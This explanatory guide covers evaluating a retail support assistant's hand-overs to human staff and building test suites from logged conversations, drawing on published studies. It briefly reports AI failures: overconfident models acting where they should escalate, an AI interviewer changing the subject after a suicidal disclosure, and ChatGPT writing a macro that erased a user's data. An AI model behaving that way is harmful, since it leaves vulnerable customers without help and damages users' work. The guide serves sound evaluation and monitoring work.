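The chats handled without a human were quick, and their customers were about as likely as others to come back with the same problem. But these customers gave much lower ratings, which would not show up in the share of chats handled without a human.

The worst results came when software called in a human because the customer was already frustrated. These escalations tended to come late in the chat, and the workers who took over sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other escalated chats. Earlier escalation might have helped, but the experiment did not randomize when escalation happened. Some of these customers may have had harder problems to begin with, which matching on known details of the chat, customer and worker cannot rule out.

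### When a hand-over is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the assistant will fail if it carries on, L the cost of that failure and C the cost of human handling. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × L, and handing over costs C. The assistant should hand over when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

Suppose a human contact costs the shop $6 and a failed refund costs $40 in repeat contacts and lost business. The assistant should then hand over a refund when its chance of failing is above 6/40, or 15%. If a failure in an account-takeover case costs $500, the threshold falls to 6/500, or 1.2%. An assistant with a 5% chance of failing at either should therefore handle the refund itself but hand the account-takeover case to a human.

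Handling a higher share of chats without staff can lose money. Using the same numbers, a new version that handles 5,000 more refund chats a month without staff saves $30,000 in staff time, but if more than 750 of those chats fail, the failures cost more than that.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) states the rule in terms of success: the assistant should act only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − C/L. The paper proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the probabilities are accurate. An assistant that overestimates its chance of success by 10 percentage points would handle refunds itself even when the true risk of failure was as high as 25%.

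The rule assumes that the human always succeeds. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a paper on AI agents that pass difficult work to a more senior agent, drops this assumption. If the human fails with probability h, handing over costs C + h × L, and the threshold becomes C/L + h. With a 5% human failure rate, the refund threshold rises from 15% to 20%. For account takeovers, a 3% human failure rate raises the threshold from 1.2% to 4.2%, so the shop needs to know how well its staff handle these cases.

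A threshold of 1.2% is also hard to apply one conversation at a time. Even to show that the average failure rate is below 1.2%, the shop would need 250 independent takeover cases without a failure, because seeing no failures in n cases gives about 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. It may be simpler to hand over all 5,000 reports a month for $30,000, since failures would cost $75,000 if the assistant handled them alone and failed on 3%.

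### Why the model's own judgement needs testing

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models decide when to hand over to a human. The models predicted recorded outcomes, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan, and then chose to act on the prediction or escalate. Each prompt gave the usual accuracy of such predictions. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at an accuracy of about 53%, and GPT-5-nano at 91%. Two other models escalated so often that their fitted switching points were above 100%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted where it would switch.

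When the researchers left out the accuracy figure, the models' choices implied overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Telling a model the penalties for errors and escalations helped, especially when it also reasoned for longer. When an error carried four times the penalty of an escalation, GPT-5-mini chose the option with the lower expected penalty 65% of the time at baseline, 76% when the prompt stated the penalties and 87% when it also reasoned for longer. Another model, fine-tuned on worked calculations, chose that option nearly 100% of the time, but only about 84% without the accuracy figure.

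The support assistant's task is harder than most of those in this experiment because customers don't supply accuracy figures. The shop can use its suite to estimate the failure rate for each intent, then write rules based on those rates into the prompt. It should also rerun the escalation cases whenever it changes models, because a new model may hand over far more or less often under the same instructions.

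### Where the correct answer comes from

Each test case needs a label for what the assistant should have done. The most direct source is written policy. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a rule that the assistant must escalate when a customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. A rephrased request counts as a repeat, but a message that adds a new question or fact does not.

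Even this rule is hard for some graders to apply. On a benchmark of 371 support dialogues, GPT-5.4-nano received the whole policy in one prompt and was right only 56% of the time about whether the assistant had followed the rule. Its accuracy rose to 82% when Mazza and Levi split the policy into narrow questions and used code to combine the answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 91% with questions developed in the same way. The much more expensive GPT-5.5 reached 89% using the undivided policy.

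Policy can also require escalation when evidence is missing. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) tests a credit-checking system on 23,000 cases, including some where necessary data sources did not respond. The basic version decided 55.1% of the cases with missing data anyway. A version that checked for missing evidence and tried to recover it decided only 6.5% of them. The shop could make the order database unavailable in some of its own test cases and label those cases as requiring escalation.

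When no policy covers a case, experts can read the conversation and judge whether it needed a handover. For *Time to Transfer* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2020), experts labeled every message in 7,500 Taobao chats, marking where a customer asked for a human, received an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative emotion. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was high (kappa of 0.92 and 0.89 on the two parts of the data). In medicine, *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) requires fresh labels from clinicians before any clinical claim.

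Expert labels identify an exact message, although a hand-over one message earlier may be just as good. Liu and colleagues therefore give partial credit. With one correct moment and one predicted moment d messages away, the basic score is

exp(−d² / 2T²)

where T is the tolerance in messages. An error of one message scores 0.61 with a tolerance of 1 and 0.95 with a tolerance of 3. Another setting penalizes lateness more than earliness. At one such setting, with a tolerance of 1, a hand-over one message early scores 0.72 and one message late 0.37. The shop might use this for account takeovers, where delay costs more.

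A third source of evidence is what the staff member did next. The escalation was necessary if they overrode the refund window, which the assistant has no authority to do, and probably unnecessary if they only read out the tracking page. This evidence exists only for conversations that reached staff, so it can't show which other conversations should have been escalated.

A log records only one course of events, so it can't show whether the assistant would have succeeded in a chat it escalated, or whether a human would have done better in one it failed. The matched chats at Taobao offer a partial answer, but they estimate what happens when a human handles the whole conversation rather than taking over halfway. The shop could get better evidence by sending a small random share of refund chats to staff and comparing their results with those of the chats the assistant kept. It should not randomly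 leave some victims of account takeovers with the assistant, because that could do serious harm.

Some labels also go out of date. Policy may always require a human for a bereaved relative, but a conversation that needed staff because the assistant had no tool for changing an address will need a new label once the assistant gets that tool.

### A rubric and three hard cases

Each case can have one of three labels: must hand over, must not hand over, or either is acceptable. The third label avoids penalizing a reasonable choice in a borderline case. If a hand-over takes place, the rubric adds criteria for how well it went.

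| Criterion | Grader |
|---|---|
| The assistant hands over, or keeps the conversation, as the label requires | Code |
| The transfer happens within one reply of the event that calls for it | Code |
| The conversation reaches the right team | Code |
| The note to staff gives the request, the result of the identity check, the actions taken and what remains to be done | LLM judge |
| The assistant tells the customer that a person will take over, and why | LLM judge |

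In the first hard case, a customer asks where a parcel is and demands a human in the same message. The cost rule favours keeping the conversation, since looking up a parcel rarely fails. But ignoring the demand may anger the customer and lead to the kind of late escalation that went badly at Taobao. A sensible label for the first demand is "either", meaning the assistant may transfer at once or give the delivery date and offer a human. After a second demand, it must hand over.

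This rule requires a count of demands. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that keeps one. The system uses signals in the conversation to propose an escalation, then applies fixed rules to decide whether it is appropriate. A rule triggered by a keyword in a single message would also transfer a customer who wrote, "I spoke to a human yesterday and it's sorted."

In the second case, a customer wants a refund for the kettle and adds that they no longer see the point in going on. The refund rubric could pass a reply that handles the refund perfectly but ignores the disclosure. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) found a similar gap with simulated patients. The AI interviewer uncovered 88% of the relevant facts, against 39% for clinicians, but in most runs it changed the subject after a patient disclosed passive suicidal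 thoughts. The kettle case needs the label "must hand over to staff with suitable training", whatever happens to the refund.

The shop should test this disclosure with and without the order details. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test using a written case of a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. OpenAI's health assistant showed a crisis banner in all 16 variants that described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 that also included normal test results. An order number and a refund amount might similarly cause a shop's assistant to miss the disclosure.

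In the third case, the assistant correctly hands over an account takeover to a staff member, who receives no summary and asks the customer to explain everything again. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends passing on the conversation history, the user's details and every action the AI has attempted. The case should pass the first criterion and fail the fourth, so that developers fix the summary without changing a correct decision. Missing summaries also raise the cost of human handling. If they raise it from $6 to $9 per contact, the refund threshold rises from 15% to 22.5%.

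### Cases on both sides

An assistant that escalates everything would get full marks on a suite that contains only conversations that need a human. Anthropic describes the same problem with web search in its Claude.ai assistant. The team wanted the model to search when it needed current information, but not when it could answer without searching. They wrote tests for both cases, such as a question about the weather for the first and one about who founded Apple for the second. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

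The shop could write 40 cases that require a hand-over and 40 that do not, a far higher share of escalations than a proportional sample would contain. An assistant that always escalates would then score 40 out of 40 on the first set and 0 on the second. The most informative cases come in pairs that differ by one fact. For example, "I can't log in because I forgot my password" needs a reset link, while "I can't log in because someone changed my password" needs a human.

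The team should report missed and needless escalations separately, because a single accuracy figure depends on the mix of cases. Yarullin reports 97.4% escalation accuracy for a model that Intercom trained on 4 million examples. In an A/B test, which compares versions on live traffic, more customers also had their problems resolved. But Yarullin doesn't give separate rates for the two kinds of error. If 5% of a company's conversations needed a human, a model with a 2.6% error rate could miss about half of them.

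Precision, the share of escalations that were necessary, also changes with the mix of cases. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner et al., 2026) tests an assistant at the bank NatWest that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. A separate AI agent watches for customers who seem vulnerable or want to end the chat. On a set of trigger phrases, that agent's precision and recall (the share of necessary escalations that it made) were above 90%, but real customers may express distress less clearly.

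Suppose the shop's assistant scored exactly 90% on both measures in a test where half the cases needed a human. It would have wrongly escalated 10% of the cases that didn't need one. At the same rates, if only 5,000 of the shop's 100,000 monthly conversations needed a human, it would make 4,500 necessary escalations and 9,500 needless ones. Precision would fall to 32%, and the needless escalations would cost $57,000 a month.

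### How the test format changes the error rate

Health assistants make a similar decision about whether to advise a patient to see a clinician. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases in 16 variants each. It recommended care that was too slow in 52% of responses to clear emergencies (33 of 64) and care that was more urgent than necessary in 65% of responses to clear nonurgent cases (83 of 128). An assistant can make both errors often, so making it more cautious across the board would not fix both.

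However, the emergency figure comes from only four written cases about two illnesses, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of textbook emergencies, such as stroke, ChatGPT Health made none of these errors in 128 responses.

The test format also affected the results. The original test required a choice among four letters and banned clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four emergencies to six other models. Under the original format, the models recommended care that was too slow in 17% of responses. With patient-style messages, the rate was 21% when the models answered with a single letter and 50% when they answered in free text.

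All the free-text errors were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which the graders had to place in the "24 to 48 hours" category. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient had to check or report. The shop's assistant might similarly write, "If you don't recognize that address, I'll transfer you." A test that stopped there would record a missed escalation, so the simulated customer should answer before the grader decides.

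The measured error rate also depends on how an error is defined. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found rates of insufficiently urgent advice from 2% to 17%, and suggests that the lowest may reflect a narrower definition based on harm. The shop should therefore decide before testing whether a late hand-over counts as an error when the customer suffered no loss.

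Live traffic needs a separate check for missed escalations, because an alarm's own counts leave out the ones it missed. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health assistant, clinicians reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random, whether or not any software had flagged them. If such a review finds no missed crises, the 3/n rule puts the rate of missed crises below about 0.5% of all conversations. At the shop, that rate would still allow up to 500 missed escalations a month.

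## Choosing which logged conversations become test cases

The shop logs 100,000 conversations a month and may have time to turn 400 of them into test cases. The pass rate on those cases depends heavily on how the team picks them, so the selection method has to suit the question the team wants to answer.

### Matching the sample to the question

Whether a sample is representative depends on the question it is used to answer. If the shop's managers want to know how good the service is, the cases should mirror the month's traffic, because past failures don't show how most customers fare. A developer who wants to know whether an old fault has returned should use past failures, such as conversations where the assistant promised a refund and never issued it, since a random sample of traffic would contain few or none of them.

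Most teams need both kinds of set and should report them separately. Suppose the assistant passes 366 of 400 cases from ordinary traffic and 60 of 100 past failures. The average over all 500 is 85.2%. If the team adds another 100 past failures and the assistant passes 60 of those too, the average drops to 81%, although the assistant hasn't changed. Neither average shows whether a particular fault has come back, and neither estimates the share of customers who got good service, because past failures are far more common in the suite than in real traffic.

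*A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes a mix of test cases for Dash, Dropbox's workplace search assistant. One set contains the most frequent queries from employees' own use of the product, with identities removed. Another has about 150 queries the team chose to cover critical situations, such as questions without an answer and queries in languages other than English. Low-rated traces from live traffic supply further regression cases. The first set comes closest to real traffic, but ranking queries by frequency leaves out unusual ones, and employees may not ask what customers ask. Shopify samples conversations with real merchants for its labelled sets.

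### Uniform and stratified samples

In a uniform sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection. The pass rate then estimates the rate for all traffic without correction, and the sample can include requests that nobody thought to put on the list of intents. But rare intents get few cases. Of 400 sampled conversations, only about 20 would concern account takeovers.

A stratified sample divides the log into groups, called strata, and draws a set number of cases from each. If the shop draws 100 cases from each intent, it can measure account takeovers much better, but the suite no longer resembles its traffic. Suppose the true pass rates are 96% for order status, 88% for refunds, 90% for cancellations and 70% for account takeovers. The raw mean over the 400 cases would be about 86%, because takeovers make up a quarter of the suite and only 5% of the traffic. Reweighting corrects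 this by multiplying each intent's pass rate by its share of traffic:

0.50 × 96% + 0.30 × 88% + 0.15 × 90% + 0.05 × 70% = 91.4%

For traffic shares w, pass rates p and numbers of cases n, the standard error of the reweighted mean is

SE = √(Σ w² p(1 − p)/n)

where the sum runs over the intents. The table compares the two designs, with standard errors in percentage points.

| Intent | True pass rate | Uniform: cases (expected) | Uniform: SE | Equal strata: cases | Equal strata: SE |
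|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 96% | 200 | 1.4 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Refunds | 88% | 120 | 3.0 | 100 | 3.2 |
| Cancellations | 90% | 60 | 3.9 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Account takeovers | 70% | 20 | 10.2 | 100 | 4.6 |
| All traffic | 91.4% | 400 | 1.40 | 400 | 1.47 |

The 95% margin of error for account takeovers shrinks from about 20 points to 9, while the margin for all traffic grows only from 2.7 points to 2.9. This is a good trade for the shop because mistakes do the most harm in takeover cases.

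If the shop cared only about the overall figure, it could draw exactly 200, 120, 60 and 20 cases instead of leaving the mix to chance. That would reduce the standard error to 1.37. Drawing cases in proportion to w√(p(1 − p)), or roughly 149, 148, 68 and 35, would give the lowest possible standard error, about 1.32. These gains are small because differences between the intents account for only about 5% of the variance in the shop's results.

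Other products may gain more from stratified sampling. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) reports that a stratified design reduced the smallest detectable difference by an order of magnitude. Cheap labels from language models also allowed much larger samples, so stratification may not explain the whole improvement.

Software usually assigns the intent labels, and it makes mistakes. These errors don't bias the overall estimate as long as the same labels define both the strata and their shares of traffic. If a reviewer finds an account takeover among the order-status cases, the case should keep its original weight in the overall estimate, even if the team grades it with another rubric.

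The shop wants to know how many customers it served well, so it should sample whole conversations rather than individual messages. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled individual user messages uniformly in the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. That method makes a conversation with 12 customer messages six times as likely to enter the sample as one with two. Long conversations also tend to go wrong more often. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) ran a two-week pilot with 26 students, who reported failure 2.5 times as often in conversations with several turns as in single exchanges.

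### Rare failures

If none of 300 random cases fail, the true failure rate could still be near 1% by the 3/n rule. At the shop, that would mean failures for about 1,000 customers a month.

Larger samples help catch rare failures, but the improvement is slow. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) calculates that 100,000 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure whose true rate is 0.003%. The shop would need its whole monthly log to have that chance.

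Failure-seeking sampling draws on conversations where failures are likely, such as those with a complaint, a failed tool call or a staff correction. A team that only wants to collect regression cases can use whatever it finds this way. To estimate how common a failure is, the team must also sample conversations that looked fine, then adjust the estimate for the different chances of selection.

Suppose a simple filter flags 2,000 of a month's 100,000 conversations because the assistant may have misquoted the refund policy. The team reads 200 of the flagged conversations and finds 40 errors. It also reads 200 of the other 98,000 and finds one. The raw error rate is 41 out of 400, or about 10%. But each flagged conversation in the sample represents 10 in the log, and each unflagged one represents 490. The corrected estimate is 40 × 10 + 1 × 490 = 890 errors, or about 0.9% of conversations.

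The one error found among the unflagged conversations accounts for more than half of this total. The estimate would have been 400 errors if the team had found none there, and 1,380 if it had found two. The team should therefore spend its next hour of reading on conversations the filter did not flag, even though most of them will be fine.

*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) automates this process to measure how common a category of item is in many experiments at once. The method oversamples items likely to belong to the category, has a language model label the sample, and weights each label to correct for the oversampling. The weighting does not fix any mistakes in the labels.

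Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach for very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a uniform sample of 1 million. Failures that no logged conversation could trigger still need invented cases.

### What complaints leave out

Complaints and thumbs-down ratings are the easiest failures to collect, but they give a distorted picture of the service. Suppose 1% of the shop's satisfied customers and 10% of its dissatisfied customers leave a rating. With a true success rate of 91.4%, the shop would receive about 914 thumbs-up and 860 thumbs-down a month, an apparent success rate of 52%. Reweighting by intent raises this only to 56%, because dissatisfied customers are over-represented within every intent.

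*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tests the effect of selection bias on user ratings, using 10,232 chatbot responses with quality scores from GPT-4. The researchers hid the scores and simulated users who left ratings more often when they were dissatisfied. The true share of good responses was 62.5%. Raw ratings gave 26%, and reweighting by topic gave 36 to 38%, still about 25 points too low. When satisfaction had no effect on who left a rating, reweighting by topic came within a point of the true share.

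The paper's own method adds assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings, which brought the estimate to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. The paper also cites a deployed system with a raw figure of 34% and a "recovered" quality of 83%. The 83% is an estimate from an earlier publication of the method, so it can't confirm that the correction works. The shop would learn more by grading 400 random conversations, which give a margin of under 3 points, not counting grading errors.

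Many users say nothing when an assistant fails. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had a language model label 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and only 12% were plainly visible. This is partly because most of the conversations have only one question and one answer, so the user has no chance to object. In longer conversations, users gave no sign of a problem in 50% of failures.

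Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single questions. The failure rate dropped from about 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. But no users replied in this test, so it can't show how people react to newer models.

Skilled users object more often when a chatbot fails. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports a failure rate of 24% for the least skilled users, with 85.6% of those failures invisible. The most skilled users had a failure rate of 64%, but only 22.1% of their failures were invisible, because they more often pushed back and asked for changes. That is about 3 visible failures per 100 conversations for the least skilled users and 50 for the most skilled. If the shop's customers behave similarly, a suite built from complaints will mostly contain the problems of people who are comfortable challenging a chatbot.

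The number of complaints about a fault is also a poor guide to how many people have experienced it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted Reddit posts into 23 kinds of failure and then surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents. The number of posts about each kind had almost no rank correlation (0.03) with the share of participants who had experienced it. Asking participants to recall failures was also unreliable, since none of the 73 mentioned excessive flattery or apology, though 13 of the 16 asked about it directly had experienced it. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, so the individual rates are rough. Participants also tended to rate the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, which suggests that complaints may miss some of the worst ones.

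The shop should still pay attention to complaints. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), models revised responses with and without the user's feedback. The feedback led to significantly more successful fixes, but LLM judges frequently preferred the revisions that had not fixed the problem. A team that collected failures only from low judge scores would therefore miss some faults that customers had pointed out.

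### Conversations that never reach the sample

A log can also leave out whole groups of users. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise and traffic from developers' own applications. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process. They note that their estimates best represent the traffic that remained.

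Attachments would matter a great deal to the shop, because a customer with a cracked kettle is likely to send a photo. Suppose that 20% of refund conversations include one, and that the assistant passes 75% of these and 91.25% of the others. The true pass rate for refunds is then 88%, but a suite without attachments would report about 91%. In general, the error equals the excluded share multiplied by the difference between the two pass rates:

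0.20 × (91.25% − 75%) = 3.25 points

Reweighting can't fix this if the sample contains no photo cases. The shop can at least count how many conversations each exclusion removes without anyone reading them. If the number is large, it can ask some customers for permission to use their photos, or have staff photograph broken kettles and write cases using the photos.

Other conversations are missing from the logs because customers have stopped asking. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 10,536 messages from 36 students between December 2022 and January 2024. Rewriting a prompt, expressing frustration and asking for clarification all predicted that a student would use ChatGPT less or stop. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor that a student would use it more. The sample is small and the models are old, but customers could easily stop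 using a shop's assistant too if they can phone instead.

Some evidence conflicts with this. Interviews in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) suggest that even serious errors did not much change how people used AI if they felt it let them do more. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate again than people who had only imagined one. But the survey recruited frequent users of AI agents, so anyone who had given up after a failure was unlikely to take part.

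The assistant's pass rate can rise without any change to the assistant if the customers it serves badly stop using it. Suppose that 2,000 of the shop's monthly conversations concern returns of items bought with gift cards, and the assistant handles only half of them well. If all these customers switch to the phone, the overall pass rate rises from 91.4% to 92.2%. The shop should therefore compare the chat log with its phone calls and emails, and keep some gift-card cases in the suite even after they disappear from the chats.

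### Near-duplicates

When a flood closes a courier's warehouse, thousands of customers may ask the same question within a few days. These conversations belong in a sample that mirrors traffic, because each comes from a real customer. But the assistant will tend to pass or fail them together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated cases.

A standard formula gives the loss. If n cases fall into groups of m similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the effective number of cases is

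n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 400 cases come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between cases in the same group, they estimate the overall pass rate about as precisely as 133 independent cases would. The standard error rises from 1.40 to about 2.4 points.

In a regression set, the shop can usually keep one case per fault, plus a few with different wording. Otherwise, forty copies of the flood question would dominate the score. Near-duplicates are also a problem when they are split between the set developers use to improve the prompt and the set that tests it. The assistant would then pass partly because the developers had already seen the question. The team should group similar conversations before dividing them and keep each group in one set.

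The embeddings that sort conversations by topic can also find near-duplicates, but similar wording alone doesn't justify deleting a case. For instance, the paired cases about a forgotten and a changed password should both stay. Before dropping one of two similar conversations, the team should check that their tool calls and correct outcomes also match.

### Searching for faults with falling sentiment

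A user who never complains may still become more annoyed or discouraged as a conversation goes on. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these changes in mood to find faults. A reasoning model searches for past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then assesses whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change. Software groups the problems the model identifies. The search covers only users whose settings permit it.

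Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro but was ambiguous about what it should delete. ChatGPT supplied code that erased entire rows, and the user was surprised to find all their data gone. A judge that saw only the code would probably have missed the mistake. In another conversation, ChatGPT annoyed the user by ending eight messages in a row with a question about whether they wanted the obvious next step, though each question was harmless on its own.

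The search found some conversations by luck. In one, the user had asked ChatGPT to polish a distressed plea for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search flagged the distress in the draft, and the judge then identified the possible scam.

Searching conversations where violations are twice as common is more efficient, but it could still miss most violations. If 10% of conversations showed falling sentiment, and these were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would include only 18% of all violations. Selecting conversations by falling sentiment is therefore suited to finding new kinds of fault, but it can't show how common they are unless the team also samples the other conversations.

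The shop would get many false alarms, since a late parcel or a correct refusal can upset a customer however well the assistant behaves. Each flagged conversation therefore needs grading by the usual rubric before it becomes a failure case. A more capable judge may help. Sheahan tested three generations of OpenAI models on a set with extra examples of misbehaviour. GPT-5 found real problems more reliably than the older o3 and o1, with fewer false alarms.

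### How often to refresh the cases

Old conversations become less useful as customers and products change. Williams and colleagues give a rough measure of how much the source of the conversations matters. They had new models write the next reply in existing conversations, then used the results to predict how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur after release. They calculated an error factor by dividing the larger of the predicted and actual rates by the smaller, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

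Predictions from recent ChatGPT traffic were off by a mean factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for predictions from 100,000 WildChat conversations. If a fault occurs in 100 of 100,000 conversations, a prediction off by a factor of 1.75 would be 57 or 175, and one off by a factor of 2.44 would be 41 or 244. The WildChat predictions still identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

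WildChat's age can't explain the whole gap, because its conversations also come from different users, who used a free service and agreed to have their chats published. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about 67% of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tools and longer tasks than for the others. A new shop with no logs of its own that used public chats instead would probably get its worst predictions for refunds and cancellations, where the assistant has to use tools.

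Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations from long periods to cover seasonal changes, but later thought the most recent traffic might have been better. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. Updates to the model's instructions during those periods may explain part of this variation.

However, most of the largest prediction errors came from differences between the test setup and the live system, not from outdated conversations. The worst prediction was wrong by a factor of 21, but without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A shop whose test database behaves differently from its real one should fix that before replacing its test cases.

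The shop can easily update its weights every month. If December's traffic is 65% order status, 20% refunds, 10% cancellations and 5% account takeovers, the same four pass rates give an overall pass rate of 92.5% instead of 91.4%. New weights can't account for new kinds of question within an intent, so the team also needs to replace cases, perhaps a quarter of them every three months. Each time, it should run the current assistant on both the old and new sets. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a score is lower because the assistant is worse or because the cases are harder. Past failures can stay in the regression set as long as the policy behind their correct answers is in force.

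### Consent, redaction and deletion

A customer who contacts the shop about a kettle hasn't necessarily agreed to have the conversation used as a test case. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to collect personal data for specified purposes and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as needed for those purposes. These duties still apply if the shop replaces names with codes but can link each code to a customer.

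Each of these projects handled consent differently. OpenAI relied on a setting in the user's account, while WildChat's users explicitly agreed to the collection and release of their chats. In the pilot by Ojewale and colleagues, students chose which conversations to submit and could delete them later. The researchers also asked them not to submit anything sensitive. Giving users more control usually makes the sample less representative, since they may withhold the conversations in which an error would hurt them most.

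Removing personal details protects customers but can break a test case. If software replaces the order number with "[REMOVED]", the assistant can't look up the order and will ask for a number the customer has already given. If it removes the dates, nobody can tell whether the refund request came within 30 days. In an account-takeover case, the main clue may be that an email address differs from the real one by one letter, and replacing both addresses with the same placeholder would erase that clue.

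Consistent substitutes avoid most of these problems. The shop can give the customer an invented name and order number, and use the same ones in every message, tool result and database record. It can move all dates by the same number of days, which preserves the refund window, though it should check any case that depends on a weekend or holiday. Different addresses must stay different, and a suspicious email address must still look suspicious.

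Before deleting the original conversation, the team can run the current assistant several times on both the original and the redacted version. If the pass rates differ clearly, the redaction has probably changed the task. Someone should also read the redacted text, because software that looks for names and numbers may miss a story that identifies the customer. For example, a message about the death of a well-known local shopkeeper could identify the customer without naming anyone.

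Some cases will disappear from the suite when users withdraw them or the retention period ends. Ojewale and colleagues collected 206 reports but could analyze only 194 conversations, because the links to the others no longer worked. The shop should record which log entry each case came from, so that it can remove the case and every copy when it deletes the original. It also needs to keep separate scores for each intent, since a pass rate may change just because some difficult cases were removed.

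For an important regression case, the shop can write a new conversation that tests the same fault without any of the customer's words or details. It might replace the kettle with a lamp, change the price and invent a different explanation for the damage, while keeping the sequence of tool calls that caused the failure. The new case can stay in the suite after the original is gone. It will probably have fewer typing errors and half-explained problems than the real conversation, so rewritten cases are a poor substitute for the sample used to measure everyday service.

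## Replaying a logged conversation against a new version

A test case fixes where a conversation starts, but the customer's later messages depend on what the assistant writes. So the shop can't test a new version by feeding it an old conversation one message at a time.

In the logged kettle conversation, the customer reports the crack and asks for a refund. The old assistant asks for the order number and, once the customer gives it, asks for the postcode on the account to verify the customer's identity. The customer gives that too. Suppose a candidate version instead answers the first message by asking whether the customer would prefer a refund or a replacement. The next message in the log is an order number, which doesn't answer the question. The candidate may ask again, receive a postcode and fail a case that it would have handled well with a real customer.

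The mismatch can also help the candidate. If it responds to the order number with "Thanks, I'm looking into it" and never asks for the postcode, the next logged message supplies the postcode anyway and the refund goes ahead, whereas a real customer would still be waiting.

Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, give the formal version of the problem. Let u_t be the user's message at turn t, a_t the assistant's reply, and h_{t−1} everything before that turn. The probability of a whole conversation is the product, over all its turns, of

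P(u_t | h_{t−1}) × π(a_t | h_{t−1}, u_t)

Here π describes how the assistant behaves and P describes how users respond to a given history. A new version changes π but not P. The log contains examples of P only for histories the old assistant helped create, so it can't show how this customer would have answered a different reply. Likewise, it contains tool results only for the lookups the old assistant made.

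The mismatch grows with the length of the conversation. If 20% of the candidate's replies would have changed the customer's next message, the logged customer messages still fit after three replies in about 51% of conversations (0.8³).

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays users' original messages but changes the assistant's earlier replies, to measure how a model's own past text affects its final answer. The paper states that its results exclude any effect of users adapting to the changed replies. The shop can't exclude that effect, because it wants to know whether the customer gets the refund.

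Teams have four main ways to deal with the problem.

| Method | What comes from the log | Faults it can detect | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate one reply | Everything before that reply | A bad reply in a realistic situation | Errors that build up over several replies |
| Replay recorded tool results | The results of tool calls, and sometimes of model calls | Faults in changed code | Anything that happens after the candidate needs a result nobody recorded |
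| Rebuild the environment | The state of orders, accounts and policies at the start | Wrong lookups and wrong actions | Faults that depend on data missing from the rebuilt version |
| Simulate the customer | The customer's goal, facts and manner | Failures over a whole conversation | Failures that only real customers' behaviour would expose |

Rebuilding the environment solves the problem for tools but not for the customer's messages, so teams often combine it with a simulated customer.

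### Regenerating one reply

The simplest method is to cut the log just before one of the old assistant's replies, have the candidate write its own reply, grade it and stop. The customer's earlier messages all fit the history the candidate sees, so no mismatch can arise. The kettle log has three starting points, one after each customer message.

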